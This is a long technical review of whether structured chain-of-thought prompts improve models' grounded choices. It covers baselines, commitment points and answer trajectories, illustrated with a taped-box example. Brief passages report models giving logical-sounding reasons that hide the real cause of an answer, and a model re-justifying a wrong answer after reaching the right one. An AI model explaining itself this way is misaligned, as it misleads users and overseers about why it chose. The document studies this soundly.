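# Whether structured chain-of-thought prompts improve grounded decisions

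## What a structured prompt is supposed to change

A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt tells a language model to write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022, mainly for arithmetic and logic puzzles, and people now also use it for choices, such as which diagnosis fits a patient's record or which software tool an automated assistant should call. Prompts for choices often tell the model to list the options, describe their properties, check the constraints and then choose. A CoT prompt that fixes the steps or headings like this is a structured scaffold. Much of its appeal is that a careful person would follow the same steps, but only testing can show whether a model that writes them out also chooses better.

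### How written steps can add computation

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, so whatever the model has written becomes input for every later step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion. If f is the function that takes a text and returns the next token, then f⁰(x) = x for a prompt x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), where the dot joins the new token to the end.

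Writing out intermediate steps can help a language model because it allows more computation before the answer. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each new token. A model that must answer at once has only those layers in which to finish a series of dependent operations, while one that writes 200 tokens first runs the layers 200 more times and can use the intermediate results in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, transformers without intermediate steps cannot solve certain simple sequential problems at scale, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Adding a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length helps little. A transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's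 length, and with polynomially many steps it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough for any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

These proofs concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights. A trained model may write wrong steps, or its later computation may ignore them (*Understanding LLM Failures*, 2026). On small arithmetic problems, at least, models do appear to compute intermediate values as they write. One check in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) replaced a model's internal state just before the chain with the state from a different problem. This did not change the intermediate value the model then wrote in any of 40 pairs.

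Choosing among a few described objects does not require a long series of steps in which each result depends on the one before. A model could in principle compare three short descriptions in a single pass. The theory therefore gives a strong reason to expect gains in arithmetic, but a much weaker one to expect them in choosing.

### From worked examples to scaffolds

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting began with worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put up to eight of them before each arithmetic question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer shows 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before stating the total. Examples in standard prompts at the time gave only the total. With the worked steps, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school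 math problems.

That study included two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning, which gave it extra tokens without any content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as the standard prompt, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and that they had to come before the answer. However, the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which meaningless filler tokens did improve performance. Wei and colleagues also found very small or negative effects on one-step arithmetic and a minimal gain on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

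In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples from the prompt and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." The sentence raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The wording mattered a good deal. On another arithmetic set, accuracy was 78.7% with the full sentence, 57.5% with "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", slightly below the 17.7% with no addition.

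On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options included a child's room and a house. The model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it chose the house, which was wrong even though each step was reasonable. The model gave three answers to another question that allowed only one. These results fit a later analysis of 20 benchmarks, cited by Pan and colleagues, in which CoT prompts brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic and helped far less or even hurt elsewhere.

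"Think step by step" leaves the content and order of the reasoning to the model, whereas a scaffold specifies both. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that go further, in which the model keeps its intermediate results in a table and edits the table as it goes. In native reasoning, the model has been trained to reason before it answers, without a prompt telling it to. In the Qwen3 models studied in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), special markers separate this reasoning from the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch the reasoning off. Such a model may have worked through a problem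 before it writes the first heading of a scaffold, which makes the scaffold's contribution hard to isolate.

### The taped box

A grounded decision is a choice that must follow from evidence supplied in the text, image or environment, and not from general plausibility. One small example will serve throughout. It adapts an illustration from Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, an experiment on choosing household objects as tools. A direct prompt for it might read:

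> Packing tape holds a cardboard box shut. Three objects are at hand. The key is rigid steel and has a serrated edge. The spoon is rigid steel and has a smooth, rounded edge. The sponge is soft and absorbent. Which object is best for opening the box? Give only its name.

A scaffold keeps the description and the question and replaces the last sentence:

> Before you answer, (1) list the objects, (2) describe the physical properties of each, (3) state what each could do to the tape, (4) check each against the task, and (5) name the one object you choose.

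The model can choose from three candidates: the key, the spoon and the sponge. The key is correct, and the two wrong candidates are called distractors. The key's serrated edge can cut tape, which is an affordance, an action that an object's physical properties make possible. Rigidity does not distinguish the key from the spoon, since both are steel.

The structured prompt adds no information about the objects, so any difference in the choice has to come from what the model writes before choosing. A correct answer is weak evidence of grounding. For example, people often open parcels with keys, so a model could pick the key from that association without using the description.

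### Two hypotheses

According to the comparison hypothesis, the scaffold improves how the model weighs the candidates. A direct answer can skip the sponge and the spoon. The scaffold makes the model write a line about each, so when it chooses, the recent text includes "serrated edge" and "smooth, rounded edge" along with what each could do to the tape. Pan and colleagues review evidence from inside models that such text can matter. The studies found components that pick up earlier written results and carry them forward, and Pan and colleagues conclude that CoT prompting changes the computation as well as the output format.

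According to the layout hypothesis, the scaffold changes how the reasoning looks but not which option the model chooses. Qian and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why a scaffold changed accuracy by only a few points in their experiment. They suggest that the imposed structure may reinforce a model's focus on an object it has already fixed on. Settling on an option before weighing the evidence on the others is called early commitment. A model that leans towards the spoon from the start can write "rigid, could pierce the tape" under the spoon and "too small to grip" under the key, fill in all five steps, and choose the spoon. Models can justify a choice this way. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, while the model gave logical-sounding reasons that hid the real cause.

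*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) distinguishes the form of a chain, meaning how it is written, from its mechanism, meaning what operation each step performs. In the paper's mathematical model, a chain of T steps that all apply the same rule reduces the number of worked examples needed by a factor of roughly T. This guarantee no longer holds when the steps apply different rules. The scaffold for the box mixes the two cases, since describing one object after another repeats an operation, while listing, checking and choosing are different operations. However, the theorem concerns learning from examples, and an instruction supplies none, so it only suggests why scaffolds might give uneven results.

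The hypotheses can be true together. A scaffold could improve the comparison in one model and only the layout in another, or it could improve the descriptions of the objects without changing the choice.

### Five signs of a better comparison

Telling the hypotheses apart requires tests where their predictions differ. If the scaffold improves the comparison, five results should follow, though none is conclusive alone.

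1. Accuracy rises over a baseline that contains no reasoning. The gain from a prompt is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy in the direct-answer baseline, the condition without prompted reasoning. Many models write out reasoning even after an instruction to give the answer alone, as Ariel and colleagues found, and the baseline then already includes part of the effect. If the model meets the direct prompt about the box with a paragraph on edges and tape, the test compares one piece of reasoning with another.

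2. The favoured option moves towards the right one during the reasoning. Datta and colleagues track this with forced answer completion: they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and make the model answer at once. The result is a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer before any reasoning. The commitment point is the place after which the answer no longer changes. A series that runs spoon, spoon, key, key shows the text doing some work. A series that reads "key" throughout shows no such contribution, although the answer is right, so the informative cases are those that the model gets wrong at A₀.

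3. The gold margin widens. This is the model's score for the correct candidate minus its score for the strongest distractor. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, take as the score the logarithm of the probability that the model generates that candidate's number as its answer. With invented scores of −0.5 for the key, −1.2 for the spoon and −4.0 for the sponge, the margin is 0.7, and the key is about twice as probable as the spoon. A margin of 2.3 would make it ten times as probable. Accuracy registers only whether the margin is above zero, so the margin can reveal a change that accuracy misses. But it might also widen merely because the model has just written "key" several times, with no better use of the evidence.

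4. The choice changes when a decisive fact changes. Give the spoon the serrated edge and the key a smooth one, and the answer should become the spoon. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, contains groups of cases built on this principle. In one pair, a shipping fee of 24.03 Swedish kronor keeps the total price just under a buyer's limit, a fee of 24.05 takes it just over, and the correct answer turns from yes to no. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports pair accuracy on these cases, which gives credit only when the model gets both members right. A model that picks the key out of habit would be right in half of the individual box cases and in none of the pairs.

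5. Accuracy falls less as candidates are added. Put a ruler, a candle, a towel and a dozen more objects beside the box, and a sound comparison should still find the serrated edge. Lin and colleagues test sets of 5 to 160 candidates with exactly one correct answer in each. What counts is the slope. If the baseline falls from 90% to 60% as the set grows and the scaffold falls from 95% to 65%, the scaffold has helped by five points at every size and has done nothing about the difficulty of comparing many things.

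The list omits well-ordered text because both hypotheses predict it. A model that follows instructions will write the five steps for the box whether or not they affect its choice, so the steps show only that it followed the format. Correct sentences are better evidence, but they can also lead to a wrong choice, as in the toy car example. Written steps are still useful for finding errors. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in wrong answers to GSM8K problems, they judged 46% almost correct, with a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

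## How the baseline changes the measured gain

A prompt's measured gain depends equally on how the model answers with and without the prompt. If a model already works through the objects beside the taped box before naming one, the gain will be small even if reasoning helps that model a great deal.

### Requested and forced answers

Evaluators usually get a direct answer by asking for one. Ariel and colleagues call this the requested baseline. Of the 20 published comparisons they checked, 16 had no safeguard against a model that ignored the request and reasoned in its reply. Their alternative is the forced baseline, in which the evaluator writes the opening of the model's reply and cuts the reply off a few words later. For the box, the evaluator might start the reply with "Object:" and stop the model after a word or two, before it can describe the edges and tape. This is forced answer completion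 applied before any reasoning has begun.

Their study, from November 2026, compared the two baselines on 29 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. Each model answered under three conditions: with "Let's think step by step", with a request for only the final answer, and with a forced answer of at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The researchers later tested the findings on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA. Small changes in wording can shift accuracy, so they drew 24 prompt templates at random and averaged each model's gain over them.

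The study measures how often models ignored the request with w, the share of a model's answers to that request that run past 16 tokens. The average w was 32% on BIG-Bench Hard and 43% on each of the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. A long answer does not always contain reasoning, since some models only restate the question. In a sample of 2,525 answers, a judge model found a real reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. It found one in at most 1% of the short answers, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

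The extra text raised the baseline. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of the requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of answers with the CoT prompt. Where the requested answers were short, their accuracy was close to that of forced answers (24.3% against 27.9%).

The wording of the request also affected w. When the prompt did not mention working at all, w on GSM8K was 100%. When it forbade working "under any circumstances", w was still 33%. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested. Examples can also change how much a model reasons. Five solved questions, shown with only their answers, cut w on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. These examples seemed to lower accuracy by 5.67 points within the requested baseline, but raised it by 2.87 points within the forced baseline.

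### Correcting for unprompted reasoning

A short calculation links the two baselines. Let C be a model's accuracy with the CoT prompt, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as CoT answers and its short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

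The gain over the requested baseline is thus the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by (1 − w). It falls from the full forced-baseline gain when the model never reasons unasked (w = 0) to zero when it always does (w = 1).

The choice of baseline made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its native reasoning switched off, and it was still the most accurate of the 36 models they tested on both mathematics benchmarks. When asked for only the answer, it still wrote long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. The CoT prompt raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. The correction gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, so unprompted reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the two gains. The MATH-500 row below comes from 398 questions and the other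 rows from 100 each.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers (w) | Gain over requested baseline | Gain over forced baseline | Forced gain × (1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Since w differs so much between models, the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to gain more. A second model that gained 10 points over its forced answers and never reasoned unasked would gain less than Qwen4-Max on MATH-500 against the forced baseline (10 points compared with 16.0) but more against the requested baseline (10 compared with 2.7). Among the 29 models, switching the baseline reversed the order of 18% (BIG-Bench Hard) to 21% (MATH-500) of pairs. Prompt wording alone does not explain this, because two random templates under the same baseline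 put 92% to 96% of pairs in the same order.

Switching the baseline also affects whether stronger models appear to benefit more. On MATH-500, each extra point of baseline accuracy was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain with the forced baseline, but only 0.03 with the requested one. If capable models appear to gain little from CoT prompts, they may already have been reasoning in the control condition.

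The correction is only approximate. The formula assumes that long requested answers close the whole gap between forced and CoT accuracy, but in the median model they closed about half of it on MATH-500. Correcting the forced gains still reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order, from 84 to 24 of 406 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

### Where the correction fails

HotpotQA is the closest of the four benchmarks to a grounded decision, because the model must find its answer in ten Wikipedia passages that come with the question. It is also the one where the correction failed, as switching baselines still reversed 21% of model pairs. The median gain from the CoT prompt was only 0.7 points, so small differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models. The average gain was 0.9 points over the requested baseline and −1.3 over the forced one. The correction could not remove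 this difference in sign, because multiplying by (1 − w) can shrink a gain but cannot turn a loss into one.

Length was also a poor sign of reasoning on HotpotQA, because many correct answers are long names. Only 20% of answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Household objects have short names, so length may work better for choices like the one about the box. Even then, this correction is least useful when gains are small, as with a scaffold that moves accuracy by one or two points.

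Forcing answers can also introduce distortions. When asked for answers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long ones for only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the evaluator began its replies. Starting the replies evidently helped this model in some way unrelated to written reasoning.

Strict scoring caused a different error. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ministral 3 14B often gave its forced answer in a form that the strict rule rejected, so its forced accuracy was 18.1% under that rule and 49.7% under a rule based on the answer's content. The model's apparent gain from the CoT prompt was 60.4 points under the strict rule and 35.2 points under the content-based rule.

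Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. The forced baseline comes closer to showing what written reasoning adds compared with answering without it. The requested baseline shows what a user would gain by changing the prompt, if the user's own request has the same wording. If a team does not yet know how it will run its models, Ariel and colleagues recommend testing half of the questions under each baseline.

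### Models that reason without the prompt

Two other studies fit this account, although neither used a forced baseline. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, June 2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It compared three prompts. The first included an instruction to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and the second an instruction to think step by step. The third had neither instruction and also left out the answer format required in the other two. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

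The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the five models without native reasoning. The smallest gain in this group, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. The prompt helped the three models with native reasoning much less. Accuracy rose 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A direct prompt does not switch native reasoning off, so for these three models the comparison shows only what prompted reasoning adds to native reasoning.

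Some of the ordinary models behaved similarly. With no added instruction, most replies opened with brief reasoning, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking such models to think step by step had little further effect. For anyone considering a scaffold, the practical alternative is often a plain question, which may already lead the model to reason, rather than a question that forbids explanation.

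The report also found that step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones for the ordinary models (5 to 15 seconds) and 20% to 80% longer for the reasoning models (10 to 20 seconds). The prompt made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. Meincke and colleagues infer that reasoning can help with hard questions while causing occasional errors on easy ones.

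The second study, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026), had no direct-answer baseline. It gave models GSM8K problems in three main ways: with no instruction, with "Let's think step by step", and with worked examples from the dataset. The models date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current flagship models.

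Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% with no instruction, 86.1% with the added sentence, and at most 74.2% with worked examples. Qwen2.5 followed the same pattern, scoring 88.6% with no instruction, 90.9% with the sentence, and at most 87.6% with examples. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, improved with both prompts, from 67.3% with no instruction to 81.4% with the sentence and as much as 80.3% with examples. In one problem about mixing drinks, Llama first gave the wrong answer of 16 liters, then worked out the correct answer of 15, but went on to justify 16 again.

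Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples show a model how to reason, but they also make it imitate an unfamiliar style. A model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance and is still distracted by the style. When the researchers replaced the dataset's examples with solutions that Mathstral had written itself, accuracy recovered to 83.6%, about the same as with no examples. This suggests that the unfamiliar style had lowered accuracy. Scaffolds contain instructions but no solved examples, so the result applies to them only by analogy. Still, it offers one way a prescribed form could lower accuracy for models that need no help.

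### What developers now advise

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published advice for developers has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, tells users to avoid CoT prompts because these models already reason internally, and adds that such prompts can sometimes hurt performance. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters" because, according to its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, detailed instructions left over from older prompts can add noise and narrow the model's search. This resembles the concern about early commitment, though the guide gives no experiment to support it.

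OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal tests on coding agents, leaner system prompts (the standing instructions an application gives a model) raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%. The changes included removing repeated instructions and examples, so these results do not isolate the effect of prescribed reasoning steps. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers matters such as initiative and writing style but does not discuss reasoning steps.

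Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends general instructions over prescriptive steps and reports that a prompt such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a handwritten plan. It treats manual CoT prompting as a fallback for when native reasoning is off. It still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, and for long documents it suggests having the model quote the relevant passages before starting the task. A developer could therefore follow this advice and still ask for the evidence on each candidate, while leaving the rest of the reasoning to the model.

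OpenAI advises against prompting a model to reason when it already does so on its own, but the advice changes when native reasoning is off. GPT-5.2's reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before replying, and the default is "none". At that setting, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* recommends encouraging the model to think or to outline its steps before answering.

Direct answers are also harder to get from the newest models. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none" as a reasoning setting, and native reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 still reasoned at medium effort or above when told to answer without deliberating. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's models have also rejected requests in which the user writes the start of the final reply, which rules out a forced baseline like Ariel and colleagues'.

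### Could the baseline explain differences between model families?

In the household-objects experiment in *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues asked models to pick an object for each task and say how to use it. A scaffold raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points for Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, changed it by about a point or less for the Qwen3 models, and lowered it by 0.2 to 1.2 points for three GPT models. Early commitment may be the reason, but differences in how much the models reason without being prompted to could produce much the same pattern.

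Suppose written reasoning raises every family's score by 4 points over a forced answer. A model with a w of 2% would then show a gain of 3.9 points over its ordinary answers, and a model with a w of 90% would show a gain of 0.4. The second model may be comparing the objects well, but it does so in both conditions.

This calculation cannot produce the losses, because (1 − w) is never negative. The losses may be due to chance. With about 1,400 tasks and accuracies near 14%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 1.3 points, larger than any of the three declines. If the imposed format slightly lowers accuracy, as Pushkin and colleagues propose for worked examples, that could also turn a gain near zero into a loss.

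Some evidence suggests that the models that gained most do not reason much unasked. Ariel and colleagues found that, when not asked to reason, Ministral 3 14B gave long answers to 0.1% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the other model that gained most, the figure was 20%. These rates come from different tasks and prompts, and the rate can vary widely within one model. Ministral's was 34% on MATH-500.

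The evidence on GPT-5.2, which Qian and colleagues also tested, is less favorable to the baseline explanation. In one set of runs they varied its temperature, which controls how random the output is, and kept the other settings the same. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none", so native reasoning was probably off in those runs. If the scaffold runs used the same settings, any unprompted reasoning must have appeared in the visible reply. This could have happened, since OpenAI says the model builds plans and intermediate structure by default. The task also required each model to say how the object should be used, but that explanation could inform the choice only if the model wrote it before naming the object.

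A few run settings and one additional condition would settle most of this:

- **Native reasoning.** The reasoning setting for each model, with the number of hidden reasoning tokens in both conditions, would show whether GPT and Qwen3 models were already reasoning before the first heading of the scaffold.
- **The direct replies.** Their length, and the order in which they give the explanation and the object's name, would show how much visible reasoning came before each choice.
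- **A forced condition.** With native reasoning off, the evaluator would begin the reply with the field for the object's name and stop the model once it has filled that field in. If the baseline explains the pattern, accuracy should fall for the GPT and Qwen3 models, and the scaffold's gain over these forced answers should be similar across families. If GPT-5.2 still gains nothing, its unprompted reasoning cannot be the reason.
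- **A plain CoT prompt.** Running "Let's think step by step" alongside the scaffold would separate the value of reasoning in general from the value of the prescribed steps. A family that gains from the plain prompt and not from the scaffold would point to a problem with the format.

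## When a model settles on an option

A forced baseline is the answer a model gives when it has to choose before writing any reasoning. Forcing an answer again after each sentence of reasoning shows when the favoured option stops changing, and so whether the written steps affected the choice.

### How forced answer completion works

Datta and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning, then divide the text into sentences R₁, …, Rₙ and build n + 1 shortened versions. Version i contains the original prompt, the first i sentences, the marker that ends native reasoning, and the opening of the required answer format up to the place where the answer belongs. The model then fills in the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D at that place and record the highest.

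The recorded answers form the answer trajectory (A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ). The last switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ:

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ },

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. The commitment point is the position just after it, c = t* + 1, since every forced answer from there on is the same. If N(i) is the number of reasoning tokens up to the end of sentence i, the model writes N(n) − N(c) tokens after the commitment point.

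A model's answer often changes for a sentence or two and then changes back. Datta and colleagues therefore also report a smoothed trajectory, in which a new answer counts only once it has held for k sentences in a row.

### A trajectory for the taped box

Suppose a model writes eight sentences about the box, each ten tokens long. The forced answers below are invented, and the smoothed column uses k = 2.

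| i | Sentence | Forced answer | Smoothed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning yet) | spoon | spoon |
| 1 | There are a key, a spoon and a sponge. | spoon | spoon |
| 2 | The spoon is rigid and might pierce the tape. | spoon | spoon |
| 3 | The key is rigid too, and its edge is serrated. | key | spoon |
| 4 | A serrated edge can saw through tape. | key | key |
| 5 | A spoon is easier to hold, though. | spoon | key |
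| 6 | But its rounded edge would slide off. | key | key |
| 7 | The sponge is too soft to cut anything. | key | key |
| 8 | So the key is the best choice. | key | key |

The forced answer changes three times, and the last change comes between sentences 5 and 6. So t* = 5, the commitment point is sentence 6, and 20 of the 80 tokens follow it. Smoothing removes the brief return to the spoon, which moves the commitment point to sentence 4 and doubles the number of tokens after it to 40.

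Other definitions give different results. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first place where a forced answer matches the correct one. Here that would be sentence 3, even though the spoon comes back two sentences later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer when stopped at some point from whether its answer stays correct at every later point tested.

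### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two reasoning settings. They used 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, 500 math problems with single-token answers, 1,000 questions that required the model to write a search query, and 1,000 requests that required it to pick one tool from a list. Two search queries counted as the same answer if a separate model rated their meanings as nearly identical. The table shows the unsmoothed results.

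| Task | No switch, Qwen3-4B | No switch, range over all models | Switches per query, Qwen3-4B | Tokens after last switch, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 50.3–67.9% | 3.59 | 555 (36% of reasoning) |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 8.0–31.2% | 7.15 | 847 (43%) |
| Search query | 53.5% | 53.5–88.4% | 0.85 | 148 (65%) |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 87.3–99.0% | 0.21 | 647 (41%) |

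The differences between tasks fit the theory of written computation. Answers usually changed during the chain of thought in math problems but hardly ever in tool selection, which is much closer to choosing an object for the box.

According to the paper's main figures, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both figures are close to averages of the smoothed results. Without smoothing, the model changed its answer in about 37% of queries, and the mean of the four task averages in the table is about 550 tokens.

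The token figures also seem to leave out queries without a switch. Under the formula, all the reasoning in such a query comes after the commitment point, so including these queries would push the share for tool selection close to 100%, but the reported share is 41%. If they are left out, the tool-selection figure is based on about 23 of the 1,000 queries, or a dozen after smoothing, although it makes up a quarter of the overall average.

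Answers changed more often on harder questions, but many still stayed the same throughout. The share that never changed was 27% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition; 36% on GPQA Diamond; and 39% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

### How far into the reasoning the answer settles

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied forced answers to a task whose prompt contains all the evidence. GPT-OSS-20B received a text map of a small maze, in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then chose one of four moves. The researchers forced a choice at up to 80 places in each of 1,276 decisions.

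The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, and a median of 524 tokens followed it. The model settled earlier in short reasoning (32% of the way through in the shortest quarter of cases) than in long reasoning (60% in the longest quarter). In the 753 decisions with an identifiable explicit statement of the chosen move, the forced answer had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

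The model's favoured move changed six times on average before the commitment point. About 68% of the sentences before that point described the map, compared with 29% afterwards, so the model did much of its reading of the map before it settled on a move. Still, in 37% of decisions it settled before it had mentioned any move as a candidate.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) forces a model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and measures its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence over the previous one. On four benchmarks of mathematics, logic and science, a Gemma 4 model typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The rise was often abrupt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second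 largest.

The study included only cases in which the model was wrong without reasoning and reasoning then raised its confidence by at least 0.5. The results therefore describe how reasoning works when it helps, and can't be used to estimate how often a model has settled on an option before it starts reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. They altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems and then forced an answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the numbers were altered before the boundary, and in 95% when the same share was altered after it. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the model's input still included the intact first part when the later numbers were altered, but included only the altered part when the earlier numbers were.

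A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For the multiple-choice questions it got wrong after reasoning, they scored every option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning text. The wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the halfway point in 33.8% of these errors, and did so later in the rest.

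On average, the correct option began slightly ahead of the wrong one (0.285 against 0.268) but had fallen behind by the 25% mark (0.266 against 0.285). The sample contains only questions that ended in a wrong answer, so any early lead for the correct option had to disappear at some point. The reversal therefore does not by itself show that the first quarter of the reasoning caused the errors. The 33.8% rate also applies only to errors, and the study gives no matching rate for questions the model got right.

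### Whether the changes are improvements

Changes of answer during reasoning do more good than harm on exam questions and mathematics. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B before any reasoning, its accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60.3 on numeric ones. Reasoning must therefore have corrected a wrong answer in at least 14.6% of the multiple-choice questions, even though most answers never changed.

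The text after the commitment point contributed much less than the text before it. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the model had settled on an answer. Stopping the model once the classifier predicted that it had settled saved 483 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

More reasoning could also lead a model away from a correct answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They found 379 places in its reasoning on competition mathematics problems where it gave the correct answer if made to answer immediately, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the places, and a few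 problems caused most of the losses.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why long reasoning can look harmful when it is not. Among unfinished reasoning texts, accuracy declined with length because the model finished easy problems early, leaving the hard ones in the sample. When the researchers followed the same texts from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20.0 points for a related 7-billion-parameter model.

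Results in the maze were much less favourable. Okcu and colleagues examined 682 changes in the model's favoured move across a sample of 46 decisions. The model went from a poor move to an optimal one 182 times and from an optimal move to a poor one 161 times. In 66 of the 161 changes for the worse, it correctly answered six questions about the surrounding walls, the key and the door both before and after the change. Correct descriptions under a scaffold's headings would not reveal this kind of failure.

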